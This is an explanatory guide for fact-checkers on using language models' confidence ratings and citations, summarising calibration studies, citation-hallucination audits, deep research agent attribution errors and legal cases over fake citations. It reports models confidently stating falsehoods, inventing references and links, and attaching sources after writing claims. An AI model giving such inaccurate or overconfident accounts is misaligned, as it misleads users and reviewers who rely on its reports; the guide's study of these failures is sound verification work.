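Reviewers usually check reports, which contain many claims that nobody asked about individually. Meyer and colleagues also had DeepSeek Flash write five claims about each of 20 people and state its confidence in each claim. Wikipedia supported or contradicted 88 of the 100 claims. The model's average confidence was 92% for the supported claims and 83% for the contradicted ones, and the AUROC was 0.884. That is the highest claim-level figure here, but only five claims were wrong, and the model had rated one of them at 90% or more.

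Larger tests on smaller models give lower figures. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) used biographies of 183 people. *Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) tested biographies and long answers to general questions, before and after training a model to rate each claim.

| Test | Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies, Qwen3-8B (Wang and Stengel-Eskin) | P(True) | 0.625 |
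| | Agreement with other samples | 0.771 |
| | Agreement plus corrected P(True) | 0.767 |
| Biographies, Gemma-3-4B (Wang and Stengel-Eskin) | P(True) | 0.683 |
| | Agreement with other samples | 0.787 |
| | Agreement plus corrected P(True) | 0.793 |
| General long answers, FactBench (Liu and Wang) | Stated number, before training | 0.541 |
| | Stated number, after training | 0.667 |

On FactBench, the untrained model's ratings were almost useless. Today's leading models would probably do better, judging by their results on trivia, but a reviewer can't assume that a model with an AUROC above 0.9 on trivia questions will do as well on a forty-claim report.

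How well stated confidence picks out wrong answers also depends on the subject. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) tested three open reasoning models on 17 sets of questions, most of them multiple choice. The average AUROC of a single stated confidence score was 0.79 in business and engineering, but 0.64 in history and 0.57 in law. Stated confidence was least helpful in law and history, where professionals have particular reason to check details.

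### Which signal is best

Studies disagree about whether asking a model for its confidence works better than measuring how often its samples agree. Tian and colleagues found that the confidence numbers models stated were usually better calibrated than the frequency of an answer over ten samples. On SimpleQA questions, however, Wang and Stengel-Eskin found that for GPT-4.1 the probability of the answer's own tokens had an AUROC of 0.800, agreement between samples 0.750, and P(True) only 0.644. One possible explanation, from *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), is that the signal that looks better can change with the method of comparison, even when the answers are the same.

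Combining signals looked promising in the largest of these comparisons. Del and colleagues averaged a model's stated confidence with the agreement between its answers, using just two samples:

| Subject | One stated number | Agreement, eight samples | Both signals, two samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.713 | 0.794 | 0.842 |
| Science and engineering | 0.738 | 0.755 | 0.802 |
| Humanities and other subjects | 0.685 | 0.713 | 0.749 |

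Combining both signals with two samples worked better than using either signal alone with eight. Meyer and colleagues averaged a stated number with agreement among three more samples and found no reliable benefit. But their test included so few wrong answers that it could have missed a moderate benefit, and the stated numbers alone had left little room for improvement.

DeepSeek repeated four of its nine wrong answers in all three further samples, and Sonnet repeated two of its eight. A model that has learned a falsehood repeats it. Disagreement between samples is therefore a good reason to check a claim, but a fact-checker can't safely skip a claim just because the samples agree.

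The model's stated confidence is the obvious starting point because it takes almost no effort to get. If the reviewer has time for one more step, sampling a second answer is likely to help more than asking further questions about the first.

### Why models are confident when they are wrong

One cause of overconfidence is the scoring that Kalai and colleagues describe, which rewards a guess over an admission of ignorance. Training on human feedback, in which people compare answers and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the kind they prefer, may also contribute. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* cites research arguing that this training penalises expressions of uncertainty, so the model learns to sound sure. Tian and colleagues compared the open model Llama 2 70B before and after such training and found that its token probabilities had generally become less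 well calibrated.

A second cause is that a model's confidence in a claim can rise simply because the claim appears in the prompt. Wang and Stengel-Eskin call this suggestibility. A model with no information about the actor Kang Ji-hwan might give 60% to the claim that he was born in 1980 and, in a separate conversation, 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990. The two claims can't both be true, so the percentages should not add up to more than 100%.

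In a test on 1,000 trivia questions, Qwen3-8B stated its confidence in its own answer and in the rival answers it generated, each in a separate conversation. The sum of these confidences tended to be higher for questions it had got wrong. The correction divides the confidence in the original claim by this total whenever the total is above 100%. For example, if the model gives 60% to each of two birth years, the total is 120% and the corrected confidence is 50%. On the Qwen biographies, combining the correction with agreement between samples reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.433 to 0.076, but ranked claims no better than agreement alone.

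The most common fault in small models is that nearly all their confidence ratings are close to the maximum. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) asked Gemma 3 4B a thousand trivia questions. The model gave near-maximum confidence 97.7% of the time but answered only 57.2% of the questions correctly, and its ratings had an AUROC of 0.554. A simple classifier using the model's internal activity reached up to 0.837 on the same questions. This fits Nguyen and colleagues' finding that a model can contain information about its own reliability that its behaviour doesn't reflect.

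*Scaling Truth* (Qazi, Khan and colleagues, 2025) reports a related pattern in nine older models, tested on 5,000 claims that professional fact-checkers had already judged. Llama-2 7B gave a definite verdict on up to 88% of the claims, and about 60% of its verdicts were right. GPT-4o reached up to 89% accuracy but gave definite verdicts much less often. An organisation that can afford only a small model may therefore get more errors and fewer signs of which claims need checking.

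Larger and newer models also have this problem. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, came first for factual recall on the AA-Omniscience test. *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* reports that it came only 15th on a companion measure of how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining or admitting ignorance. The model was evidently not as good at recognising what it didn't know as it was at recalling facts.

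Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which documents the model's tests and risks, describes a more cautious model. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial guide to the card, reports that on one multilingual fact test the model answered "Unsure" 55.2% of the time and was wrong 12.1% of the time, the lowest error rate in the comparison. These two figures can't establish that the model is "well-calibrated", as the guide says. If all the remaining responses were right, about 27% of its answers other than "Unsure" were wrong. Declining to answer keeps many errors out of a text, but the reviewer still needs a way to rank the claims that remain.

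Confidence ratings are especially unreliable for questions with a false premise. Abbasli and colleagues found that their claim-level ratings for GPT-4o were very well calibrated on ordinary trivia (an expected calibration error of 0.006) but poorly calibrated on questions built around common misconceptions (0.412). The model stated the misconceptions fluently and with high confidence. If a reviewer's request contains a mistaken assumption, the claims that follow from it may well get high ratings.

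### Training a model to rate itself

Developers can train a model to give better confidence ratings, most directly by rewarding it for them. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examines the reward y − (p − y)², where p is the model's stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99 points. A wrong answer loses 0.81 points at 90% confidence but only 0.01 at 10%, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right.

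Training the open model Qwen3-8B this way lowered its ECE but did not raise its AUROC. A model learns from the ratings it tries, and before training, fewer than 5% of Qwen3-8B's ratings were below 50%, so it mostly learned to shift from one high number to another. After training, its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder set of mathematics problems than on an easier set, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

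To fix this, they first train the model on examples with an equal number of responses at each confidence level. The target confidence for each response is the average of the model's success rate on that question and the result of that attempt (1 if correct, 0 if incorrect). Adding this round of training improved calibration and discrimination for all five reward methods they tried, on 16 sets of mathematics and reasoning problems.

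Cacioli had the same difficulty with Gemma. In his first attempt, he trained it only on questions that it usually got right, so it saw almost no examples of low confidence, and AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509. When he included the questions it got wrong, AUROC rose to 0.774. The model then stated a confidence of either 5% or 95% for almost every answer, and 22.3% of the answers at 5% were right, compared with 77.1% of those at 95%. Its accuracy also fell, from 57.2% to 49.7%. Cacioli had not planned the second attempt and describes it as exploratory.

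For long texts, Liu and Wang trained a model to list its claims, with a confidence for each, before writing the answer. They trained confidence and accuracy in separate stages because a model rewarded for both at once can learn to state high confidence for everything. AUROC rose from 0.541 to 0.667 on FactBench and from 0.591 to 0.669 on LongFact, another set of general questions. On biographies it fell from 0.691 to 0.676, though the share of correct claims rose from 45.7% to 65.9%.

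Another option is to train a separate output that scores each answer. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026), such an output had an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.80 for three conventional classifiers. A reviewer who uses a commercial chatbot cannot do any of this herself, but she can test models and choose one that is good at rating its own claims.

### Asking for confidence and testing it

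The request can be short:

> For each claim in the list, give the probability from 0 to 100 that it is right. Rate each claim separately, and do not change its wording.

Numbers are better than "high", "medium" and "low" for picking out wrong claims. Tian and colleagues found that models expressed uncertainty at least as well in numbers as in words. A three-level scale also gives many claims the same rating, so the reviewer can't use it to sort them.

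Some prompts also ask for alternative answers. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) describes one that has the model divide 100% among several candidates, including "None of the above". With ChatGPT on science questions, Tian and colleagues found that asking for four guesses instead of one cut ECE from 0.234 to 0.065. But this barely improved the ranking, so it isn't worth doing for a whole report. For a few important details, the reviewer can use the separate-conversation method instead. If the model gives 80% to a 1931 opening in one conversation and 75% to a 1934 opening in another, neither figure is reliable.

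The prompt that asks for confidence should be worded the same way for every text. When Meyer and colleagues reworded the prompt but kept the answers the same, the confidence scores moved by 4 to 8 percentage points on average. The rewording alone moved between 4% and 9% of the answers across the 80% line. A reviewer who changes the prompt or the model should not compare the new scores with the old ones.

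If the fact-checker has time, she can give the model the original request again in a new conversation and compare the two texts. A date or figure that differs between them should move up her list of claims to check. A claim's absence from the second text is weaker evidence of an error, because the second text may just cover different points.

These numbers mean little to a reviewer until she has tested them on her own kind of material. The best test is to check every claim in a text, whatever its rating. The model should rate the claims before anyone knows the results. The reviewer can then calculate AUROC by comparing pairs, as in the ten-claim example, and count the wrong claims in each confidence band.

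Anyone counting confident errors should recheck each apparent one first. In the trivia test by Meyer and colleagues, 4 of DeepSeek's 14 apparent errors were right answers that had been marked wrong against the answer key. In their biographies, 15 of the 20 claims that an automatic judge had labelled as contradicted were actually supported or impossible to settle.

A single text seldom contains enough claims to estimate AUROC precisely. With ten wrong claims among fifty, an AUROC of 0.75 has a margin of error of about 0.15, so the true figure could be anywhere from a modest 0.60 to an excellent 0.90. The reviewer can pool results from several texts of the same kind, as long as the model and the prompt stay the same. If AUROC stays close to 0.5, she should ignore the ratings and order her checks by the harm each error could do.

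## What a citation shows and how to test it

A confidence rating comes from the model alone, but a citation names a document that the reviewer can look up. Until she does, the citation is just more text from the model. A model can write a convincing reference to a book that doesn't exist, or cite a real book for a claim the book doesn't contain.

The reviewer can test a citation by asking four questions, starting with the quickest to answer. An example is the only citation in the Aldmoor paragraph, which gives Hobb's *Bridges of the Aldmoor Valley* (1978) as the source for the claim that traffic doubled within a decade of the bridge's reopening.

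| Question | How to test it | Typical failure | Hobb's book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the work exist? | Find the work itself, or a publisher's or library's record of it. | An invented title, or a web address that never worked | Pass: a library catalogue lists it. |
| Is it the one described? | Compare the title, authors, year and publisher or journal with the record. | A real title with the wrong authors, or details from two works mixed together | Pass: all the details match. |
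| Does it say what the claim says? | Find the passage and compare it with the full sentence in the text. | A work on the right subject with a different figure or a weaker conclusion | Fail: Hobb gives 400 vehicles a day at the reopening and 580 ten years later. |
| Is it reliable on this point? | Find out how the author knew, and whether better evidence exists. | A passing remark or a forum post used as evidence | Not reached |

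Traffic rose by 45% in the decade, so the book contradicts the claim that cites it. A reviewer who stopped after finding the book in the catalogue would have marked the citation as good. A reviewer needs to ask the fourth question only if she corrects the figure to 45% and keeps Hobb as the source. She would then want to know whether he counted the vehicles himself, used county records or repeated a newspaper.

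### Does the work exist?

To check a book or article, the reviewer searches for its exact title in a library catalogue or a database such as Crossref, which holds publishers' records. A failed search doesn't prove that the work is invented, because databases have gaps and references have misprints.

This is also why false references are hard to count. Zhao and colleagues, who audited 111 million references from 2.5 million papers, dealt with this by comparing periods. They searched for every title in two large databases, used a language model to clean up badly extracted titles and remove non-academic items, and looked up the rest in Google Scholar. The share of titles with no match was fairly steady until late 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and then rose sharply. The researchers took the earlier share as the normal rate of misprints and gaps, and counted only the excess as hallucinated.

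By August 2025, the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on the biology preprint site bioRxiv and 0.27% in PubMed Central's medical journal papers. On SSRN, which hosts working papers in social science and law, it was 1.91%. The estimate of 146,932 invented references in 2025 assumes that these trends continued through December. It is probably too low, because the team tested only whether titles were real. The method also can't identify which unmatched references are false.

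This check is still necessary when other people have already screened a paper. False references were 4.5 times as common in manuscripts that arXiv's moderators rejected as in those they accepted, but most still got past the moderators, and most of those that the team followed into journals remained there too. Some have since reached Google Scholar, where Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries for works that exist only as references in other papers. The reviewer therefore needs to find the work itself or its publisher's record, not just a search result.

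A familiar author's name doesn't show that a reference is real either. Real researchers named in invented references had on average 68.8% more publications than those named in comparable real references.

Most affected papers contain only a few false references. During the audit period, the share of arXiv papers in which up to a tenth of the references had no match rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half had no match rose by only 0.1 points. Spot checks can easily miss so few false references. Suppose a report has 50 references and two are false. A reviewer who checks five at random has a 19% chance of finding at least one false reference. The chance rises to 36% with ten checks and 76% with 25.

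Checking that a reference exists is quick, and software can do much of it, so it makes sense to check every reference and sample only when reading the sources, which takes longer. If a fact-checker finds a false reference in a spot check, she should check the whole list, because whoever compiled it evidently did not check the references.

### How often models invent references

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* measured how often language models hallucinate references. It tested ten models without web search by requesting papers on about a hundred topics in four fields, then compared 69,557 references with three databases. A program scored each reference from 0 to 100 by its similarity to the closest real work, with the title counting for 60% of the score and the authors and year for 20% each. References scoring below 80 counted as hallucinated. By this measure, the hallucination rate ranged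 from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

Many of these references were real ones with errors in them. Lowering the pass mark from 80 to 65 reduced the rates to between 9.3% and 23.8%. A model with web search checked a sample of 75 references that scored between 65 and 79 and judged 71 to be genuine. The lower range is therefore a better guide to how many works don't exist, because the higher range also includes references that need correcting.

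Every model did worse when the prompt asked for recent work. On average, 74.1% of references failed the stricter test when the prompt asked for recent advances, compared with 55.0% for the most important papers in the field. Recent papers have had less time to appear in training text. Both figures are well above the overall average of about 42%, presumably because the audit also included prompts that gave the models a list of real papers to choose from. A user who asks a model to recall references unaided may therefore get more false ones than the overall rates suggest. The recall prompts also required at least eight papers per topic, which may have led models to keep going after they ran out of works they knew, so a request for sources should let the model answer "none".

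The audit covered mostly small and mid-sized models and left out the largest ones, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus. But leading models also invent references when they work from memory. In the harder test by Fan and colleagues, about a third of the references that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 gave without search were false.

Newer models can produce more false references than older ones. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compared open models from 2025 and 2026 without internet access. The 2026 models, which included DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, cited far more works. As a result, the number of false references per answer rose in all four comparisons, and several-fold in three, even where the share of references that were false did not rise. Perhaps developers now train models with search tools and reward them for citing what they find, so the models keep citing when the tools are missing. This is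 conjecture, but it is a good reason to check that search is on before asking for sources.

If several models name the same work, it is much more likely to exist. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* found that 16.5% of the titles named by only one model matched a real work, compared with 87.4% of those named by two models and 95.6% of those named by three or more. Repeating the request to one model also helped. References that appeared in only one of three attempts were real 28.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% for those that appeared in at least two. Models have many chances to learn the details of a well-known paper, whereas invented details tend to vary between attempts.

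The 95.6% may be too high if it includes the prompts that supplied real papers, since models choosing from the same list will often agree. Related models also agree more often. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano shared over half of their combined titles, so agreement between models from different developers is better evidence. Agreement is most useful for compiling a reading list. For a citation already in the text, a catalogue search is faster and more conclusive than asking three models.

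### Links that don't work

A model that can search usually cites web pages, so the first test is to open the link. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested links produced by ten systems from 2024 and 2025. Eight were ordinary models with search, and two were deep research agents, which run many searches and write a long report with citations. When a link was dead, the researchers looked for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of past versions of web pages, and counted the address as invented if they found none.

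| System | Links tested | Dead | Dead, with no archived copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1 with search | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% |

Across the ten systems, 5% to 18% of links were dead, and 3% to 13% had probably never worked. The two agents together had a higher rate of apparently invented links than the ordinary search models (10.7% against 4.8%). But Gemini's agent supplied almost three quarters of the agents' links, so that comparison depends heavily on one product. OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than six of the eight ordinary models.

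The reviewer can run the same test by hand. If the Wayback Machine has a copy, the page was real and she can read it there. If it has none, the address is probably invented, although the archive never captured some real pages. She should also open a link in a browser before calling it dead, because some publishers block automated checks. In the researchers' test, 99.7% of the pages that blocked their program were live.

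Dead links are now easy to prevent. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a link-checking tool and let them correct their own citations, dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A much smaller model, GPT-5-nano, used the tool but kept proposing links it had already found to be bad. If a product checks links well, nearly every link will work, so a working link is even weaker evidence for the claim beside it.

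### Is it the work described?

A model with web search can still get the details of a reference wrong. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, all with web search, for full references to 931 papers, given each paper's title and authors. The models got 83.6% of the details right, but only 50.9% of the references were entirely correct. Accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for famous ones, which suggests that the models still relied on memory when they could have looked the details up.

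Some errors were small, such as a wrong page number. In other cases, the model gave the author, title and journal of a different paper. These errors matter more because a reviewer may read the wrong paper and conclude that the claim has no support.

The quickest check is the DOI, a permanent identifier that most journal articles have. If it leads to a different article, the reference contains an error. To repair a reference, the reviewer should copy the details from the publisher's record, because a model asked to correct it from memory can make new mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch had a program fetch official records, then asked the models to revise their references against those records. The share of references that were entirely correct rose to 78.3%.

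### Does the source support the claim?

This question takes the longest to answer because somebody has to read the source. Fan and colleagues found that it is also where models that search fail most often.

Deep research agents have a particular difficulty here. In a typical system, one program summarises web pages, a second turns the summaries into notes and a third, the orchestrator, writes the report. Facts and citations can get separated or changed at each step. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, looked for four errors in three open-source systems:

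- The program wrote something that its material did not support.
- It relied on material that had no citation.
- It used cited material but dropped the citation.
- It kept some of the citations but not all that the sentence needed.

The orchestrator made at least one of these errors in 16.8% of sampled sentences in ModelScope's MS-Agent, 30.9% in Nvidia's AI-Q and 92.5% in TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model. The separate program that drafts MS-Agent's chapters made errors in 61.6% of its sentences. Programs that summarised one page at a time had lower error rates, between 0.9% and 14.9%. A sentence that combines several sources is therefore more likely to contain an unsupported claim than one that summarises a single page.

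These rates are rough because they come from 20 research questions, and the model that judged the sentences agreed with people on 76% of a sample of 50. Hirsch and colleagues compared each sentence with the material its program had received, not with the original web pages, so the rates leave out errors that were already in that material.

To test whether a source supports a claim, the reviewer should find the relevant passage and read around it, because a keyword search can mislead. In *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, a United States federal appeals court, disciplined two lawyers over briefs with false citations. The lawyers had cited one real case for the point that reports on conditions in a country can support an asylum claim. That case's only mention of such reports is that those in an earlier case had "little probative value". A search for "country reports" would have found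 the passage and seemed to confirm the citation.

The reviewer should also check whose view the cited passage expresses. A court may describe an argument in its opinion before rejecting it, and the order lists mistaking such an argument for the court's decision as a common error of legal AI tools. The Ninth Circuit suggests that inaccuracies about real cases may be more dangerous in the long run than invented cases, because lawyers and judges are less likely to notice them.

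Quotations need a word-for-word comparison with the source. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Reminder* (2025) quotes lawyers who had confirmed that their cases were real and relevant but had not compared the quotations with the opinions. Removing the quotation marks doesn't solve the problem. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who removed them after his opponents found invented quotations, but left the false descriptions of the cases in place.

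### Is the source reliable on this point?

A source can match a claim exactly and still be poor evidence for it. In the tests by Rao and colleagues, 18.2% of GPT-5.1's links went to Reddit, compared with under 1% for the other two models. A Reddit thread may be a good source for what users dislike about a phone, but not for the safe dose of a medicine.

The reviewer should ask how the cited source's author could have known the fact. A book on bridges may be careful about engineering but repeat an unsupported story about the local economy. If the source cites another work for the point, she should go to that work. She should also check whether a later correction or a more authoritative source has replaced the cited source, and whether the cited source counts as independent.

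### Sources attached after the claim

A language model usually writes a claim before the reference for it. When it works from memory, it has to produce a reference to fit what it has already written. A system with search can do something similar with real sources, by drafting a sentence and then looking for a page that supports it. A source may therefore support a claim without being where the claim came from.

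The source still counts as evidence if it supports the claim. But the reviewer can't assume that the model read it and reported it faithfully, so she should check every detail in the sentence, not only the one she found. Searching for agreement can also turn up a page that supports a disputed claim and miss better evidence against it. For Aldmoor, a search for "bridge traffic 1935–1945" is a fairer test than one for "traffic doubled".

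A bad citation doesn't prove that the claim is false. One quotation in the *LNU* briefs was missing from the case the lawyers cited but did appear in another real case. A reviewer who finds a bad citation should reject it and treat the claim as unchecked.

People also attach sources to claims they have already written. The opening brief in *LNU* cited two cases that did not exist, "Eduardo v. Garland" and "Lay v. Holder". The lawyers called these typographical errors and asked to replace them with the real cases *Udo v. Garland* and *Lai v. Holder*. They also asked to change "affidavits" to "corroboration" in one claim, apparently to suit the new case. The judges read both cases and found that they did not support the arguments they were cited for. The Ninth Circuit suspended both lawyers from practising before it for six months, largely because they had not been honest about where the errors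 came from.

In a Nevada case from the same year, a corrected brief failed again. Techdirt's *NCOSE Lawyers Got Caught Citing Fake Cases* (2026) quotes the order by Judge Andrew Gordon. A local lawyer had used AI to prepare a motion for a client whom he represented together with attorneys from the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a campaign group. The other side pointed out that some sources did not exist, some quotations were not in the cited cases and some cases did not support the arguments. The lawyers dismissed these complaints as quibbling. After a further notice about misquotations in their reply, they filed corrected versions about a month later, but the amended motion "still contained AI hallucinations". (The headline says that it had "more fake cases", which is more specific than the quoted passage.)

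Six of the group's attorneys were on the case. The local lawyer and one of the six both said that the group's attorneys were supposed to double-check his citations. The judge struck the false filings and refused to put all the blame on the local lawyer. A reviewer who finds a bad citation should test its replacement with all four questions and recheck the other citations from the same draft. She should also record who opened each source, so nobody assumes a colleague did it.

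### Claims without a citation

A claim without a citation may still be supported by the model's sources. In AI-Q, the orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in the final reports. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were unsupported statements. In the rest, the information was in the orchestrator's material but a citation was missing or incomplete. The reviewer can't tell these cases apart by looking at the sentence, so she should treat an uncited claim as unchecked.

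A citation at the end of a paragraph may apply to every sentence in it or only the last. A fact-checker should assume it applies only to the last claim until she has opened the source and found the others there.

A fact-checker looking for a missing source can start with the works already cited in the text, because the model may have used one of them and dropped the citation. She can also ask the model for a source, as long as the prompt allows it to answer that it has none. Any source it gives is attached after the claim was written, so it has to pass the same four questions. If she finds nothing, she can leave common knowledge uncited, but she should cut any other claim or tell readers that it is unconfirmed.

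Ten of the thirteen Aldmoor claims have no source. The opening date is probably easy to find in a county record. The claim that the engineers ignored a warning is an accusation of negligence, and it should be removed if no source can be found.

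## Deciding which claims to check first

Once the reviewer has a list of claims, a confidence rating for each and the results of her citation tests, she has to decide which remaining claims to check first. The best order depends on how long each check would take, how harmful an error would be and how easily it could be corrected, as well as how likely the claim is to be wrong. A misquotation can bring a complaint or a lawsuit, while hardly anyone will notice that a company's founding date is a year out. Some claims also take fifteen minutes to investigate, and the reviewer still can't tell whether they are true.

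### Value per minute

Park and colleagues combine these differences in one score, which they call review value:

value = r × c × h / q

Here r is the chance that the claim is wrong, c is the chance that checking a wrong claim leads to a correction, h is the harm if the error stays in, and q is the number of minutes the check takes. Harm has no natural unit, so this example uses a scale from 1 (trivial) to 5 (serious). All the figures are invented.

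| Claim | r | h | c | Minutes (q) | Expected harm removed (r × c × h) | Value per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cited statistic | 0.25 | 4 | 0.9 | 3 | 0.9 | 0.30 |
| Quotation | 0.10 | 5 | 1.0 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Founding date | 0.20 | 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Vague causal claim | 0.50 | 3 | 0.2 | 15 | 0.3 | 0.02 |

The first three checks take six minutes and remove 1.6 units of expected harm. The causal claim is the riskiest of the four, but checking it takes fifteen minutes and removes only 0.3 units. A reviewer with fifteen minutes who ranked claims by risk would check only the causal claim.

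The inputs are guesses, but the order doesn't depend on getting them exactly right. The causal claim's value would have to be ten times higher to equal the founding date's.

Sorting by value per minute is a shortcut that can go wrong when checks are long. Suppose a reviewer has ten minutes left. Checking one claim takes six minutes and would remove 1.8 units of harm, while checking either of two others takes five minutes and would remove 1.4 units. The six-minute claim has the best rate, but checking it leaves too little time for either of the others, which together would remove 2.8 units. Finding the best set of claims to check is a knapsack problem. When most checks take only a few minutes, little time is left unused, so sorting is good enough.

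### A test of the rule, and the errors it missed

Park and colleagues tested the rule on their 720 answers about company accounts and scientific findings, again with time for 144 reviews. The wrong answers contained five kinds of planted error. The two main rankings used the same estimate of risk, based on comparing each answer with its source. An error counted as repaired only if a fixed procedure could restore the right answer from the data, as it can when somebody has changed a number in a table.

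| Order of review | Wrong answers left unreviewed | Wrong answers still exposed after repair | Errors repaired, out of 360 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.800 | 0.911 | about 32 |
| Risk alone | 0.605 | 0.881 | about 43 |
| Review value | 0.600 | 0.716 | about 102 |
| Best possible | 0.600 | 0.600 | 144 |

Both rankings found almost as many wrong answers as was possible with 144 reviews, but not the same ones. Ranking by risk alone filled the queue with errors that the procedure couldn't repair, so it led to only about eleven more corrections than a random order did.

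Few reports contain as many errors as a test set in which half the answers are wrong. When the researchers reduced that share to one in five, ranking by risk left 28.0% of the wrong answers unreviewed and ranking by review value left 21.2%. After repair, 70.7% were still exposed with the risk ranking and 54.7% with the review-value ranking.

The paper's data also support a serious objection to the rule. This table shows the settings for each kind of error and how many errors of that kind the review-value ranking reached in one run.

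| Planted error | c | h | c × h | Reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 | 56 of 60 |
| Reversed direction, such as a rise for a fall | 0.81 | 1 | 0.81 | 30 of 60 |
| Unsupported addition | 0.42 | 2 | 0.84 | 13 of 60 |
| Conclusion that doesn't match the evidence | 0.20 | 3 | 0.60 | 45 of 120 |
| Overstated scope | 0.09 | 2 | 0.18 | 0 of 60 |

Every overstated-scope error stayed unreviewed, which was almost inevitable given the values the researchers had set by hand for c and h. An answer that is certain to overstate its scope scores 0.18, the same as an answer with an 18% chance of containing a wrong number, even though the researchers had rated the scope error as twice as harmful. If wrong answers are weighted by harm, ranking by risk alone did better than ranking by review value, leaving 54.9% of the total harm unreviewed rather than 66.8%.

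The advantage after repair also depends on the settings. Park and colleagues calculated c by multiplying two scores, one for whether the evidence shows what needs correcting and one for whether there is a single clear correction. When they raised both scores by 0.2 for every kind of error, the advantage disappeared (0.888 against 0.881). Smaller random changes usually preserved it. The experiment is weak evidence for dividing by q because no person repaired anything and the main test gave every check the same cost.

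The rule is still useful, but a reviewer should also count cutting or narrowing a claim as a repair. Park and colleagues gave no credit for removing a bad statement, but an editor always has that option. For the vague causal claim in the first example, the reviewer can spend two minutes changing "caused" to "came before" instead of fifteen minutes researching it. Then c is 1.0, q is 2 and the value is 0.75 per minute, which puts the claim at the top of the list. However, half the time the original was right and the edit removes a true statement. If the argument depends on that statement, it is worth researching for the full fifteen minutes.

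She should also set aside perhaps ten minutes out of fifty for claims about scope, cause and overall conclusions, and rank them only against one another. Otherwise, the dates and figures in a long report will keep these claims at the bottom of the list.

### Rating claims one by one or choosing a set

Most reviewers will get their first estimate of r from the model's stated confidence. They can ask the model to rate each claim separately, or to read the whole list and pick out the claims a person should check.

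Dela Cruz, Hendrickx and Larson (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Confidence-based Check Set Selection*, compared two ways of using a language model to select the 20% of its classifications that a disaster manager should check. Models first classified 6,000 tweets about earthquakes, floods and other disasters, either as useful or not useful for humanitarian aid or by the type of information they contained. In the first method, the model gave each classification a probability of being right, and the researchers took the 20% with the lowest probabilities. In the second, the model saw up to 100 tweets at once and chose the set directly. The researchers shuffled each list ten times and kept the tweets that the model chose most often.

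The table gives accuracy after a person has corrected every error in the selected set, averaged over the disasters.

| Model and task | Before review | Random set | Rated one by one | Chosen from 100 at once | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, useful or not | 73.8% | 79.2% | 86.8% | 89.3% | 92.7% |
| GPT-4o, type of information | 90.9% | 92.8% | 96.5% | 95.2% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini, useful or not | 82.7% | 86.3% | 90.0% | 89.0% | 99.0% |
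| GPT-4o-mini, type of information | 89.8% | 91.9% | 94.9% | 92.4% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, useful or not | 73.0% | 78.2% | 79.8% | 78.7% | 93.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, type of information | 81.6% | 85.4% | 87.5% | 85.0% | 98.8% |

The gains look small because most classifications were already right. On the second task, checking the fifth of the tweets selected using GPT-4o's one-by-one ratings cut the error rate from 9.1% to 3.5%, catching about three fifths of the mistakes. Checking a random fifth would have caught about one fifth of them. On the first task, checking tweets selected using Llama's ratings caught only about a quarter of the mistakes, hardly more than chance.

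Dela Cruz and colleagues conclude that rating tweets one by one is more reliable than choosing a set directly, although choosing a set worked better for GPT-4o on the first task. They prefer rating mainly because the direct choices were unstable. Models returned too many or too few tweets, repeated some and altered the labels that identified them. They also chose different tweets when the order of the list changed. Agreement between GPT-4o's choices from differently ordered lists of 100 tweets ranged from 0.16 to 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

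These models date from 2024, and newer ones may handle long lists better. The accuracy figures also assume that the person never makes mistakes, which the researchers admit is probably too optimistic. Still, separate ratings also give a reviewer the value of r she needs for each claim before she can weigh it against harm and cost, whereas a set chosen by the model gives her only a yes or no for each claim.

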